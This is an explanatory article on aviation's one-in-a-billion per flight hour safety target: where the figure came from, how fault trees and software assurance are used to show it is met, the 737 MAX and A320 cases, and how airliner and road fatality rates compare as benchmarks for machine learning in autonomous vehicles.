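# Aviation safety targets applied to machine learning: what failure rates autonomous systems would need, and how they could be shown

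## What does "one in a billion per flight hour" mean?

To certify a new aircraft design, the manufacturer shows aviation authorities that it is safe enough to carry passengers. Part of certification covers the aircraft's systems, such as flight controls, hydraulics, electrical power and cockpit displays. If a failure in these systems would cause several deaths, designers aim for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. British officials arrived at that figure in the Concorde era, and American and European authorities still use it.

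Engineers and regulators have since applied the figure to machine learning, which is software that learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They ask how often a self-driving car may crash or a neural network may miss a pedestrian. Some answer with aviation's one in a billion, while others think that is the wrong standard. Readers need to know what the figure counts before they can judge either view.

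In the United States, the binding text is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for large ("transport category") airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote in August 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that made the change, sets the limit in words: a catastrophic failure condition "must be extremely improbable". The one-in-a-billion figure is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular issued with the rule. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others.

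### Rates, probabilities and very small numbers

Engineers write such numbers as powers of ten. One in a thousand is 1e-3, one in a million is 1e-6 and one in a billion is 1e-9, so lowering the exponent by one means the event is ten times rarer.

A probability is a unitless number between 0 and 1, such as the chance that a pump fails on a particular flight. A failure rate is a number of failures per unit of time, such as per hour. If the rate is constant at λ per hour, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small. A pump with a failure rate of 1e-5 per hour therefore has about a 2e-5 chance of failing during a two-hour flight.

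A rate of 1e-9 per hour is hard to grasp intuitively. A person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours, so an event with a rate of 1e-6 per hour happens roughly once in a long human life, as Vincent (2021) points out in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, a short history for the International Federation of Airworthiness. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need more than three centuries to accumulate that many hours.

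### Failures, failure conditions and accidents

The one-in-a-billion figure applies to what aviation engineers call a failure condition, which falls between the breakdown of a part and crashes in general.

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended, whether it stops or does the wrong thing. If one of an airplane's generators cuts out, that is a failure, though the passengers may never notice. A failure condition is the effect on the airplane and the people in or around it that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The definition takes into account the phase of flight, the weather and outside events. Losing all electrical power in cloud is a failure condition, and in a sound design it takes several failures to cause it.

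Many different faults can lead to the same failure condition, which keeps the list of failure conditions manageable. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that is dangerous near the ground. Its software is complicated, but its only failure conditions are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear.

Accidents also have causes other than equipment failure. Airplanes in working order crash because of weather or crew mistakes. The FAA does not think it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so the calculation includes no human error rate. Instead, the manufacturer has to show that the crew can reasonably carry out any action the design relies on.

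### The severity ladder

The more severe a failure's effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives each a permitted likelihood, in words and as a numerical range.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
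| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | On the order of 1e-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work, possibly injuries | Remote | On the order of 1e-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to rely on, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | On the order of 1e-7 or less |
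| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | On the order of 1e-9 or less |

"Multiple" means two or more. A failure condition that would prevent the airplane from flying on and landing safely normally counts as catastrophic too. While the rule was in draft, Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA declined because that would have broken with long-standing practice and with the European definition. An airliner's certification therefore allows for failure conditions that kill one person at rates of up to about 1e-7 per hour.

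The numbers give the chance of a failure condition per flight hour, while the words describe how often to expect it over the life of an airplane or a fleet. If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. At 1e-5 per hour, a failure condition would occur about 600 times across the fleet, or somewhat less than once per airplane. At 1e-7 it would occur about six times, which matches the official description of "extremely remote" as a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type. At 1e-9 the expected number is 0.06, which matches the rule's definition of "extremely improbable" as not anticipated to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of the type.

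For the two rarest categories, the FAA takes "on the order of" to include results up to three times the stated value, so a calculated 3e-9 can pass as extremely improbable. It may allow more in particular cases. The FAA allows this margin because data on component failures are seldom precise enough to support a more exact limit.

The one-in-a-billion figure is also specifically a standard for airliners. In an older circular, the FAA wrote that different failure probabilities were justified for small airplanes, partly because overly strict criteria could keep useful safety equipment out of their cockpits. But Vincent reported in 2021 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) planned to apply 1e-9 to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

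### Where the billionth comes from

According to Vincent, the language of probability took hold in the early 1960s with automatic landing. These systems had so many connections and dependencies that inspectors could no longer tell they were safe just by looking at them. Concorde's systems were even more complex, which made the need for probabilistic assessment urgent.

The FAA tells the next part in an appendix to its circular. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, working on the standard for Concorde, took the probability of a severe accident from all causes to be about 1e-6 per flight hour. It estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems. Severe accidents due to systems should therefore happen less often than 1e-7 per hour:

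1e-6 (severe accidents, all causes) × 1/10 (share due to systems) = 1e-7 (all systems together)

The Concorde standard capped the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions at 1e-7 but set no limit for any individual condition.

The sum turned out to be awkward. Guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a European body that preceded EASA, explains why. As the JAA's *System Design and Analysis* has it, nobody can tell whether a design meets the 1e-7 total until every system on the airplane has gone through a numerical analysis together with all the others. The British authority got round this by assuming that an airplane has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and giving each an equal share:

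1e-7 (all systems together) ÷ 100 (assumed failure conditions) = 1e-9 (each failure condition)

Flight-control engineers could now check their design against a fixed number without waiting for the hydraulics engineers. The JAA said it had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily".

The accounts disagree about the starting point. Vincent puts the accident rate of the 1970s at roughly four per million flight hours. A tenth of that is four per ten million, and Vincent says the authorities set the limit at one per ten million because they wanted an improvement. The FAA and the JAA start from one per million, and they say the same limit only keeps new designs from being worse than existing ones. All three accounts arrive at 1e-7 and then at 1e-9, which suggests that a preference for round numbers strongly influenced the result. The result was a sensible planning figure, but nobody obtained it by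 measuring what airplane systems achieve or by asking the public what risk it would accept.

The FAA adopted the approach in September 1982 and has kept the values since. The justification is that airplanes designed using both the numbers and the qualitative rules have been acceptably safe in service.

### One failure condition or the whole airplane

The figure of 1e-9 per flight hour is the limit for one catastrophic failure condition. The limit for all such conditions together is about 1e-7, a hundred times larger. Confusing the two is the most common mistake people make when they quote the 1e-9 figure.

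In the imaginary fleet with 60 million flight hours, a failure condition exactly at its limit is expected to occur 0.06 times, so each design team can fairly say that it does not anticipate the event. If the airplane has 100 such conditions, the expected total is six. A real design may do much better, because it has fewer than 100 or because most are far below the limit. It may also do worse, since 300 conditions at the limit would total 3e-7 per hour even though each one met its own limit.

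The claim that airliners are designed to crash less than once in a billion hours is therefore wrong by a factor of a hundred, by the derivation's own figures. The factor is a thousand if accidents from every cause are counted, at the rate the British authority assumed.

One particular way an autonomous vehicle can fail, such as a steering command that swings the car into oncoming traffic, resembles a single failure condition in aviation, so its rate could reasonably be compared with 1e-9. The whole vehicle's rate of fatal crashes is not comparable, because it adds up every way of failing. It also includes mistakes that aviation attributes to the crew, since the automated driver has taken over the human's job.

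### No single failure, and other limits on the number

The FAA rule requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable (1e-9 per flight hour) and also that it not result from a single failure. If losing one valve would bring the airplane down, the design does not comply even if the valve has a failure rate of 1e-12 per hour, because the designer has to assume that the valve will fail on some flight.

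While the FAA was drafting a related rule on systems that affect the airplane's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator argued that the required analysis should exclude any single failure an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable. Boeing disagreed. The FAA kept single failures in the analysis, holding to its long-standing position that they cannot count as extremely improbable.

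The FAA makes a narrow exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation would not happen, and it forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion. On the same question, the JAA wrote that a service record in which the failure has never occurred "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

The FAA also counts as a "single failure" any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent. For example, if one leak or one mistake in the specification could disable three computers together, the loss of all three counts as a single failure.

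The FAA warns that these numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are tools for analysing hazards whose frequency engineers can estimate, such as the wear and breakage of parts with a known record. A calculated probability of 1e-9 per flight hour is not conclusive if experience shows that the failure condition can occur.

The probability calculations largely exclude design mistakes. For software, the JAA said it is not feasible to assess how many errors remain after development and testing, so the probability method does not directly apply. Authorities instead rely on development assurance, which means prescribed rigour in requirements, design, review and testing. A trained neural network is also software, so holding it to 1e-9 means requiring a numerical failure rate that aviation has not required of conventional code.

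### Averaging over a flight

The FAA defines average probability per flight hour as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur in the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they are expected to fly. In practice, analysts calculate the probability of the failure condition on an average flight for that type and divide it by the flight's length in hours. They can't lower the result on the grounds that bad weather is rare if the airplane is approved to fly in it. For example, an airplane certified to land in very low visibility must usually meet its target assuming that visibility is very low.

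MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on a personal engineering website, uses two hazards to show the effect of dividing by flight length. The first stays at 1e-9 per hour throughout the flight. The second exists only in the first 30 minutes, at 2e-8 per hour, so it adds 1e-8 to the risk of every flight, however long.

| | 10-hour flights | 2-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Steady hazard, probability per flight | 1e-8 | 2e-9 |
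| Steady hazard, divided by flight length | 1e-9 | 1e-9 |
| First-30-minutes hazard, probability per flight | 1e-8 | 1e-8 |
| First-30-minutes hazard, divided by flight length | 1e-9 | 5e-9 |
| First-30-minutes hazard, divided by one hour | 1e-8 | 1e-8 |

The steady hazard meets the limit on both airplanes. The hazard in the first half hour meets it on the long-haul airplane but is five times the limit on the short-haul one, which takes off five times as often in the same number of hours. Over ten million flight hours, the expected number of catastrophes from this second hazard is 0.01 on the long-haul airplane and 0.05 on the short-haul one.

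The table's last row follows the FAA's 2024 circular. If a failure condition matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA asks for the probability per flight to be divided by one hour, whatever the flight's actual length, so that a long cruise doesn't lower the calculated risk of a dangerous takeoff. With this method, the second hazard comes to 1e-8 per hour for both airplanes, and both fail, even with the factor of three.

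MathPages disputes this. Its *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* says that dividing by flight length lets one threshold serve both short-range and long-range airplanes. Because airliners all cruise at about the same speed, a limit per hour works as a limit on deaths per passenger-mile. For that purpose, it doesn't matter when in the flight the danger comes. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* adds that the one-hour rule departs from the European method. This is one engineer's view, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The disagreement is about what to hold constant. The FAA's method reflects the fact that a passenger runs the same risk at takeoff on a short trip as on a long one, while the older method reflects the long trip's lower risk per mile. Depending on the method, the same hazard on the same airplane can be exactly on the limit or ten times over it.

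A standby component may also fail without any sign until someone tests or needs it. Suppose that a main component and its standby each fail at 1e-6 per hour, that losing both is catastrophic, and that mechanics test the standby every 1,000 hours. The chance that the standby is already dead is about 1e-3 just before a test and averages 5e-4 over the whole interval. The chance per hour of losing the main component while the standby is dead is then 5e-4 × 1e-6, or 5e-10, which is inside the limit. If the components are just as reliable but mechanics test the standby only every 10,000 hours, the result is 5e-9 and the design fails.

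The MathPages critique also objects that the FAA's printed formula for hidden failures cannot be carried out. This looks right for the formula itself, which divides the value for one unspecified flight by the number of flights. But the surrounding text calls for summing the values over all the flights before dividing, and that method gives the 5e-4.

Each component in the example fails once in a million hours, a rate that operators of a large fleet can observe in service. The one-in-a-billion figure comes only from multiplying the two probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If a single cause can disable both components and occurs once in ten million hours, the true rate is at least 1e-7 per hour, two hundred times the calculated rate.

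## How does an aircraft maker show that the figure is met?

Manufacturers calculate the failure rate. They work out which failures would have to coincide to cause a catastrophe, find out how often each one happens, and combine the rates. Flight tests can't show that the figure is met because those of a new type last only a few thousand hours, and even a failure condition that occurred at a thousand times the 1e-9 limit would probably not occur during them.

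### Listing what could go wrong

The aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list everything the airplane has to do, such as controlling pitch (the nose moving up or down), and ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly. Losing all pitch control is one failure condition, and an elevator that moves without a command is another. The engineers assign each condition to one of the five severity classes.

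The FAA wants failure conditions classified early, because the class determines the safety objectives the design has to meet. The FAA calls the classification "necessarily qualitative", meaning that experienced people judge it. They consider whatever would make the effect worse or milder, including whether the crew could recognise the problem and deal with it. They also look at combinations, since two failure conditions that are each minor or major can be catastrophic together.

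The class also determines how much proof the FAA expects. For a major failure condition, a manufacturer can often point to similar equipment with a good service record. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed quantitative analysis. If engineers place a condition one class too low, it therefore gets much less scrutiny.

### A fault tree with two channels

A fault tree is a diagram with the failure condition at the top and the component failures that could cause it at the bottom. If any one of several failures is enough, an OR gate joins them and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. If all of them have to happen, an AND gate joins them and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

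Suppose that either of two channels can control an airplane's elevator, that losing both on one flight is catastrophic, and that the average flight lasts two hours. Each channel needs a computer, a sensor and a power supply, and the crew confirms before takeoff that both channels work.

| Part of one channel | Failures per hour |
|---|---|
| Computer | 1.2e-5 |
| Sensor | 5e-6 |
| Power supply | 3e-6 |
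| Whole channel (OR gate) | 2e-5 |

The rest takes three lines:

2e-5 per hour × 2 hours = 4e-5 (one given channel fails during the flight)

4e-5 × 4e-5 = 1.6e-9 (both fail during the flight, AND gate)

1.6e-9 ÷ 2 hours = 8e-10 per flight hour

The design meets the limit. A fleet of 1,000 of these airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would lose both channels on the same flight about once in 400 years. It would have about 120 single-channel failures every year, enough for engineers to measure the rate. The FAA asks for failure rates based on the service history of the same or similar parts, where that history exists. The rates should describe mature parts, after early defects have shown up and before wear sets in.

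Engineers also work upwards, using failure modes and effects analysis to find the failures that belong at the bottom of the tree. They take each component and determine the effects of each way it can fail. The FAA concedes that a complete part-by-part analysis is not practical for modern microcircuits. Analysts can instead work with functions and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure of a unit causes the failure condition.

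A total below 1e-9 per hour is not always enough. An example fault tree in the FAA's circular has seven combinations of failures, each sufficient to cause the catastrophe. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2e-9 for a 2.5-hour flight, or 9e-10 per hour, yet the design still breaks the rule. In the combination that contributes most, one part fails at a rate of 4e-6 per hour and the failure can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the chance that the part has already failed reaches 4 in 1,000. When two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one can stay hidden, the FAA limits that chance to 1 in 1,000. Another combination breaks the rule because, once the hidden failure has happened, the failure of a single part, at a rate of 2e-5 per hour, would cause the catastrophe. The limit for that remaining risk is on the order of 1e-5. These limits prevent a manufacturer from making up for a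 badly monitored part with a very reliable one.

### When one cause disables every channel

Adding a third identical channel to the two-channel example brings the result down to 3.2e-14 per hour, or one loss in about 3.5 billion years of continuous flight. That figure is not credible, because a single cause can disable all three channels. If only one channel failure in 1,000 came from such a cause, the true rate would be at least 2e-8 per hour, twenty times the limit. The system can stay within 1e-9 per hour only if shared causes account for fewer than one channel failure in 20,000.

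Engineers therefore spend much of their effort looking for shared causes of failure. In a zonal safety analysis, they go through the airplane area by area and ask what a failed part could do to its neighbours. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that an event outside the system, such as a burst tire, a bird strike or lightning, could damage at once. They use common-mode analysis to look for mistakes in specification, design, manufacture or maintenance that would affect every channel. The FAA's list of possible shared causes also includes a sensor that feeds several systems. Designers respond by separating wiring, using different power sources, and sometimes buying computers of different designs.

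These searches cover only the causes that somebody thinks of. Koopman (2024), an engineer who works mostly on cars, suggests in a mailing-list post, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, that once the calculated number gets low enough, unanticipated failure conditions become the main danger. He adds that the industry still seems to do well when companies don't game the process. The fault tree has no entry for an analyst's oversight, so a calculated 1e-9 is best read as the risk from known causes.

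### Why software has no failure rate in the sum

Engineers can count how many pumps have worn out and predict how many more will. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program is there from the day somebody writes it and does harm whenever the program receives inputs that trigger it. Adding a second channel that runs the same program doesn't protect against the mistake, because both channels have it.

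Engineers can test everything a simple device can do. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The agency allows manufacturers to use development assurance instead, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm.

Two industry documents describe the process. ARP4754B covers aircraft and systems, and assigns each function a level from A to E according to the worst failure condition it could cause. DO-178C covers software and lists the objectives developers have to meet at each level.

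| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that the tests have to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

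One group of objectives concerns traceability. Each requirement has to lead to more detailed requirements, then to code and to tests, and each piece of code has to lead back to a requirement. This makes it hard to add a function that nobody asked for without someone noticing.

The last column of the table describes structural coverage, which is a check on the tests. Developers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Suppose a program lets the wing spoilers open only if the wheels are turning and the airplane's weight is on them. At level A, the tests need a case where both conditions are true, one where only the first is false, and one where only the second is false, to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

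Level A does not mean that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The 8e-10 figure in the two-channel example assumes that the programs in both computers are correct. The evidence for the practice is its record in service.

A trained neural network cannot meet the traceability objectives as written. DO-178C calls for low-level requirements so detailed that a programmer can write the code from them without further information. The program that runs a network can satisfy this, but the network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set in training, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement. The higher-level requirements are also a problem, because nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

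The network passes structural coverage too easily. Its code performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single image may run every statement and show almost nothing about how the network will process the next one. EASA has begun writing separate requirements for learned components.

### What the sum leaves to the pilot

When a design relies on the pilots to deal with a failure, the manufacturer has to check that the airplane alerts them and that they will recognise the alert in time to act. Engineers, pilots and human-factors specialists judge this together, using simulator or flight tests in complicated cases. If the alert is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the analysis can treat the pilots' action as "satisfactorily accomplished", which means the calculation assumes the crew always succeeds.

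The 1e-9 figure therefore limits equipment failures and does not cover the seeing and judging that a self-driving system takes over from the driver. A driverless car's equipment must also handle every failure that an airliner's designers could leave to the pilots.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airplanes tested the assumption about pilots: Lion Air flight 610 on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019. In total, 346 people on board died. On each flight, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

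Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS took that angle from one sensor. On both flights the sensor gave a false high reading, and the software responded as Boeing had specified. The mistake was in the requirements, so counting part failures would not reveal it.

Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as major, according to Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an aviation blog that draws on the Lion Air accident report. The blog argues that a "hazardous" classification would have required a design with two channels. The rule forbids single failures only for catastrophic conditions, but the failure-rate limits support the blog's argument. A sensor that fails once in 100,000 hours just meets the 1e-5 limit for a major condition but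 fails a hundred times too often for a hazardous one, so a designer would need a second sensor. The FAA later required MCAS to use two sensors before the MAX could return to service, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

The classification depended on what Boeing expected pilots to do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the crews had not reacted as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. FAA guidance had allowed those assumptions and gave no clear direction on how to account for several alarms going off at once, which is what the pilots faced. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator session in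 which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, rather than the about four seconds assumed in the guidance, and judged the result catastrophic.

The design relied on the crew to recover when the sensor failed. If the sensor fails at 1e-5 per hour and the resulting crashes must stay at or below 1e-9 per hour, no more than one crew in 10,000 may fail to recover. Three crews are known to have met the fault in airline service, and two of them lost the airplane. The third flew the Lion Air airplane the day before it crashed. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two losses among them are enough to reject a rate as low as one in 10,000.

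The FAA completed a risk assessment on December 3, 2018, after the first crash, and a slide based on it later went into a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record. The assessment predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was left unchanged. If, for example, 5,000 airplanes each flew 60,000 hours, the rate would be 5e-8 per flight hour, fifty times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition. The FAA had already sent operators a directive on how pilots should respond, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. The Ethiopian crash happened three months after the assessment.

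Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee's majority staff concluded that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The evidence on MCAS supports at least the narrower criticism that the 1e-9 limit was never applied, because Boeing had put the hazard in a class that does not normally require a detailed fault tree.

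### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The airplane lost about 100 feet and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, which Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces.

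The suspected cause was one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) that normally control the A320's pitch. If one stops working, the other can take over, and so can other computers of a different design. But the danger here was a wrong command from an ELAC. The FAA warned in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that the malfunction could move the elevator far enough to overload the structure and prevent a safe landing, which fits the FAA's definition of a catastrophic failure condition.

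Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. A particle that strikes a memory chip can turn a 0 into a 1 without damaging the chip. The aviation newsletter Visual Approach found from records that solar radiation had been unusually low around the day of the incident. SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre, still considers a high-energy particle the most likely trigger (*Single Event Upset*). Both can be right, because cosmic rays from outside the solar system reach airliners even when solar radiation is low. The cause remains unconfirmed, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, issued in July 2026, called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

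Designers have long expected flipped bits. Daniels (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, describes the Airbus A380 landing gear system he worked on. It had redundant channels, and its software kept three copies of critical data so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. He guesses that the ELAC's programmers added a function in software version L104 and left its data unprotected. EASA has confirmed that a software update introduced the weakness. The update was meant to guard against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

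If Daniels is right, a fault tree that was accurate for the previous version was wrong for the new one, even though no component had become less reliable. Analysts can estimate how often particles flip bits at 35,000 feet, but they have no rate for a programmer forgetting to protect a variable. Development assurance is meant to catch such omissions, but it evidently missed this one.

Airplanes all over the world used the same software, so the update gave them all the same weakness. Airbus's action covered about 6,000 airplanes, roughly half the A320 family in service, and authorities required the affected ones to be fixed before their next flight. Within days, fewer than 100 were still waiting, as FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported. The approved fix was to go back to the previous version, L103+, which the FAA estimated would take three hours of labour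 per airplane, or $255.

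## How do airliners and human drivers compare on one scale?

Airliners have about one fatal accident for every 13 million hours they fly, and American drivers have about one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours on the road. Per hour, flying is therefore about four times as safe as driving. The gap looks much bigger when people compare the 1e-6 per hour often quoted for human drivers with aviation's 1e-9, because 1e-9 is the limit for only a single failure condition. The comparison also depends on the unit, since flying is about 60 times safer per mile but can be less safe than driving per trip.

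### Deaths on American and European roads

In *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles vehicles travelled, down from 1.19 in 2024. The count includes pedestrians and cyclists, and anyone who dies within 30 days of the crash.

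To turn a rate per mile into a rate per hour, multiply it by the average speed. With a rounded 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a speed of 30 mph:

1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 = 1.2e-8 deaths per mile

1.2e-8 per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.6e-7 deaths per hour

The speed is total miles driven divided by total hours spent driving, including time at red lights. The figure of 30 miles per hour is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it.

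| Assumed average speed | Deaths per vehicle hour at 1.2 per 100 million miles | At the 2025 rate of 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 2.4e-7 | 2.2e-7 |
| 30 mph | 3.6e-7 | 3.3e-7 |
| 40 mph | 4.8e-7 | 4.4e-7 |
| 60 mph | 7.2e-7 | 6.6e-7 |

The last row applies the average for all roads to a fast car, so it overstates the risk on motorways, which are safer than average. Motorways accounted for 8% of the European Union's road deaths in 2024 and rural roads for 53%, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*.

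None of the rows reaches 1e-6 per hour. At the 2025 death rate per mile, Americans would have to average 91 mph to reach that rate. 1e-6 is fine as an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is a poor benchmark because a driverless car could kill people three times as often as human drivers do and still meet it.

Newer estimates barely change the comparison. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, though the first quarter usually has the lowest rate of the year. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, separately estimated 1.12 for the first half.

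Europe is harder to put on this scale because the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a nonprofit that tracks road deaths, has deaths per distance only for countries that collect the traffic data. ETSC's *Ranking EU progress on road safety* (2026) reports 19,492 road deaths in the EU in 2025, or 43 per million inhabitants. The United States, with about 340 million people, had about 108 per million, but Americans also drive a lot, around 9,800 vehicle miles a year per inhabitant. The EU's death rate per mile would equal the American one if its vehicles covered about 3,900 miles a year per inhabitant. If they cover more, European roads are safer per mile as well.

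The safest countries do clearly better, with three of them below 3 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, according to Global NCAP's *Global Road Deaths Falling But Most Countries Off Track*, which describes an International Transport Forum report. That is less than 0.48 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.4e-7 per hour at 30 mph. American states differ almost as widely. Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025 and New Mexico had 1.59. A comparison between a machine and human drivers therefore needs to specify where the humans drive.

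### Fatal accidents in airliners

Airlines usually report accidents per flight, because most of the danger is in takeoff and landing. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) attributes 35% of fatal accidents in 2016–2025 to the landing phase, which takes up about 1% of a 90-minute flight. Cruise takes up 57% of the flight and had 10% of the fatal accidents, so a minute of landing is about 200 times as dangerous as a minute of cruise.

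Boeing also has the numbers needed for a conversion. The world's large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025 and took off 33.1 million times, so an average flight lasted 2.37 hours. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights over 2021–2025 (IATA (2026) gives one in 3.5 million for 2012–2016). Then:

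1 ÷ 5,600,000 = 1.8e-7 fatal accidents per flight

1.8e-7 ÷ 2.37 hours = 7.5e-8 fatal accidents per flight hour

IATA's figures include turboprops, which tend to make shorter flights, so the true rate per hour is probably a little higher.

A five-year average is safer to use than a single year because the numbers are so small and the organisations disagree on what to count. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, reported four fatal accidents for 2025 in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, while IATA reported eight. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) includes three in its rate, as does Boeing.

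| Organisation | Flights covered | Fatal accidents in 2025 | Per million flights | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops, including cargo and charter | 8 | 0.21 | 9e-8 |
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights | 4 | 0.11 | 5e-8 |
| Boeing | Large commercial jets | 3 | 0.09 | 4e-8 |
| Airbus | Commercial jets with more than 40 seats, including cargo | 3 | 0.09 | 4e-8 |

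The two manufacturers left out the year's deadliest accident, the June 2025 crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 260 people. Both companies exclude accidents of unknown cause, and investigators had not settled the cause of this one. Including it would raise their count from three to four.

Airline accident rates also vary by region. Over five years, African airlines had 9.37 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and those in IATA's North Asia region had 0.18. The age of the design seems to matter too. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* gives 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for the newest generation of jets, about a third of the previous generation's rate. Some of that difference may come from who flies the newer airplanes, and Airbus has an interest in crediting the technology.

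All these rates cover every cause, while the 1e-7 budget covers only the airplane's systems. Boeing's data allow a rough check on that budget. Its regional tables list 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025, five of them mainly categorized as the failure of a system, component or engine. One of the five is the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash. The Lion Air crash must be in another category, since the table for Asia and the Pacific has no system failures, and counting it brings the total to six.

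If airlines had flown 78.3 million hours in each of the ten years, six accidents would be a rate of 8e-9 per flight hour. They flew much less during the pandemic, so about 1e-8 is a fair guess. If that is right, the accident rate from airliner systems has been around a tenth of their budget. Six accidents is a small sample, though, and sorting accidents into categories takes judgment, as the two MAX crashes show.

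### How the unit changes the verdict

The next table compares American driving in 2025 with IATA's averages for 2021–2025. It assumes a 10-mile drive at 30 mph, 1.5 people per car, 1.1 deaths per fatal crash, and an average airliner speed of 450 mph.

| Measure | Driving | Flying | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes per vehicle mile | 1.0e-8 | 1.7e-10 | Flying, by 60 times |
| Fatal crashes per vehicle hour | 3.0e-7 | 7.5e-8 | Flying, by 4 times |
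| Fatal crashes per trip | 1.0e-7 | 1.8e-7 | Driving, by almost 2 times |
| Deaths per vehicle hour | 3.3e-7 | 2.4e-6 | Driving, by 7 times |
| Risk of death per person aboard, per hour | 2.2e-7 | 5.1e-8 | Flying, by 4 times |

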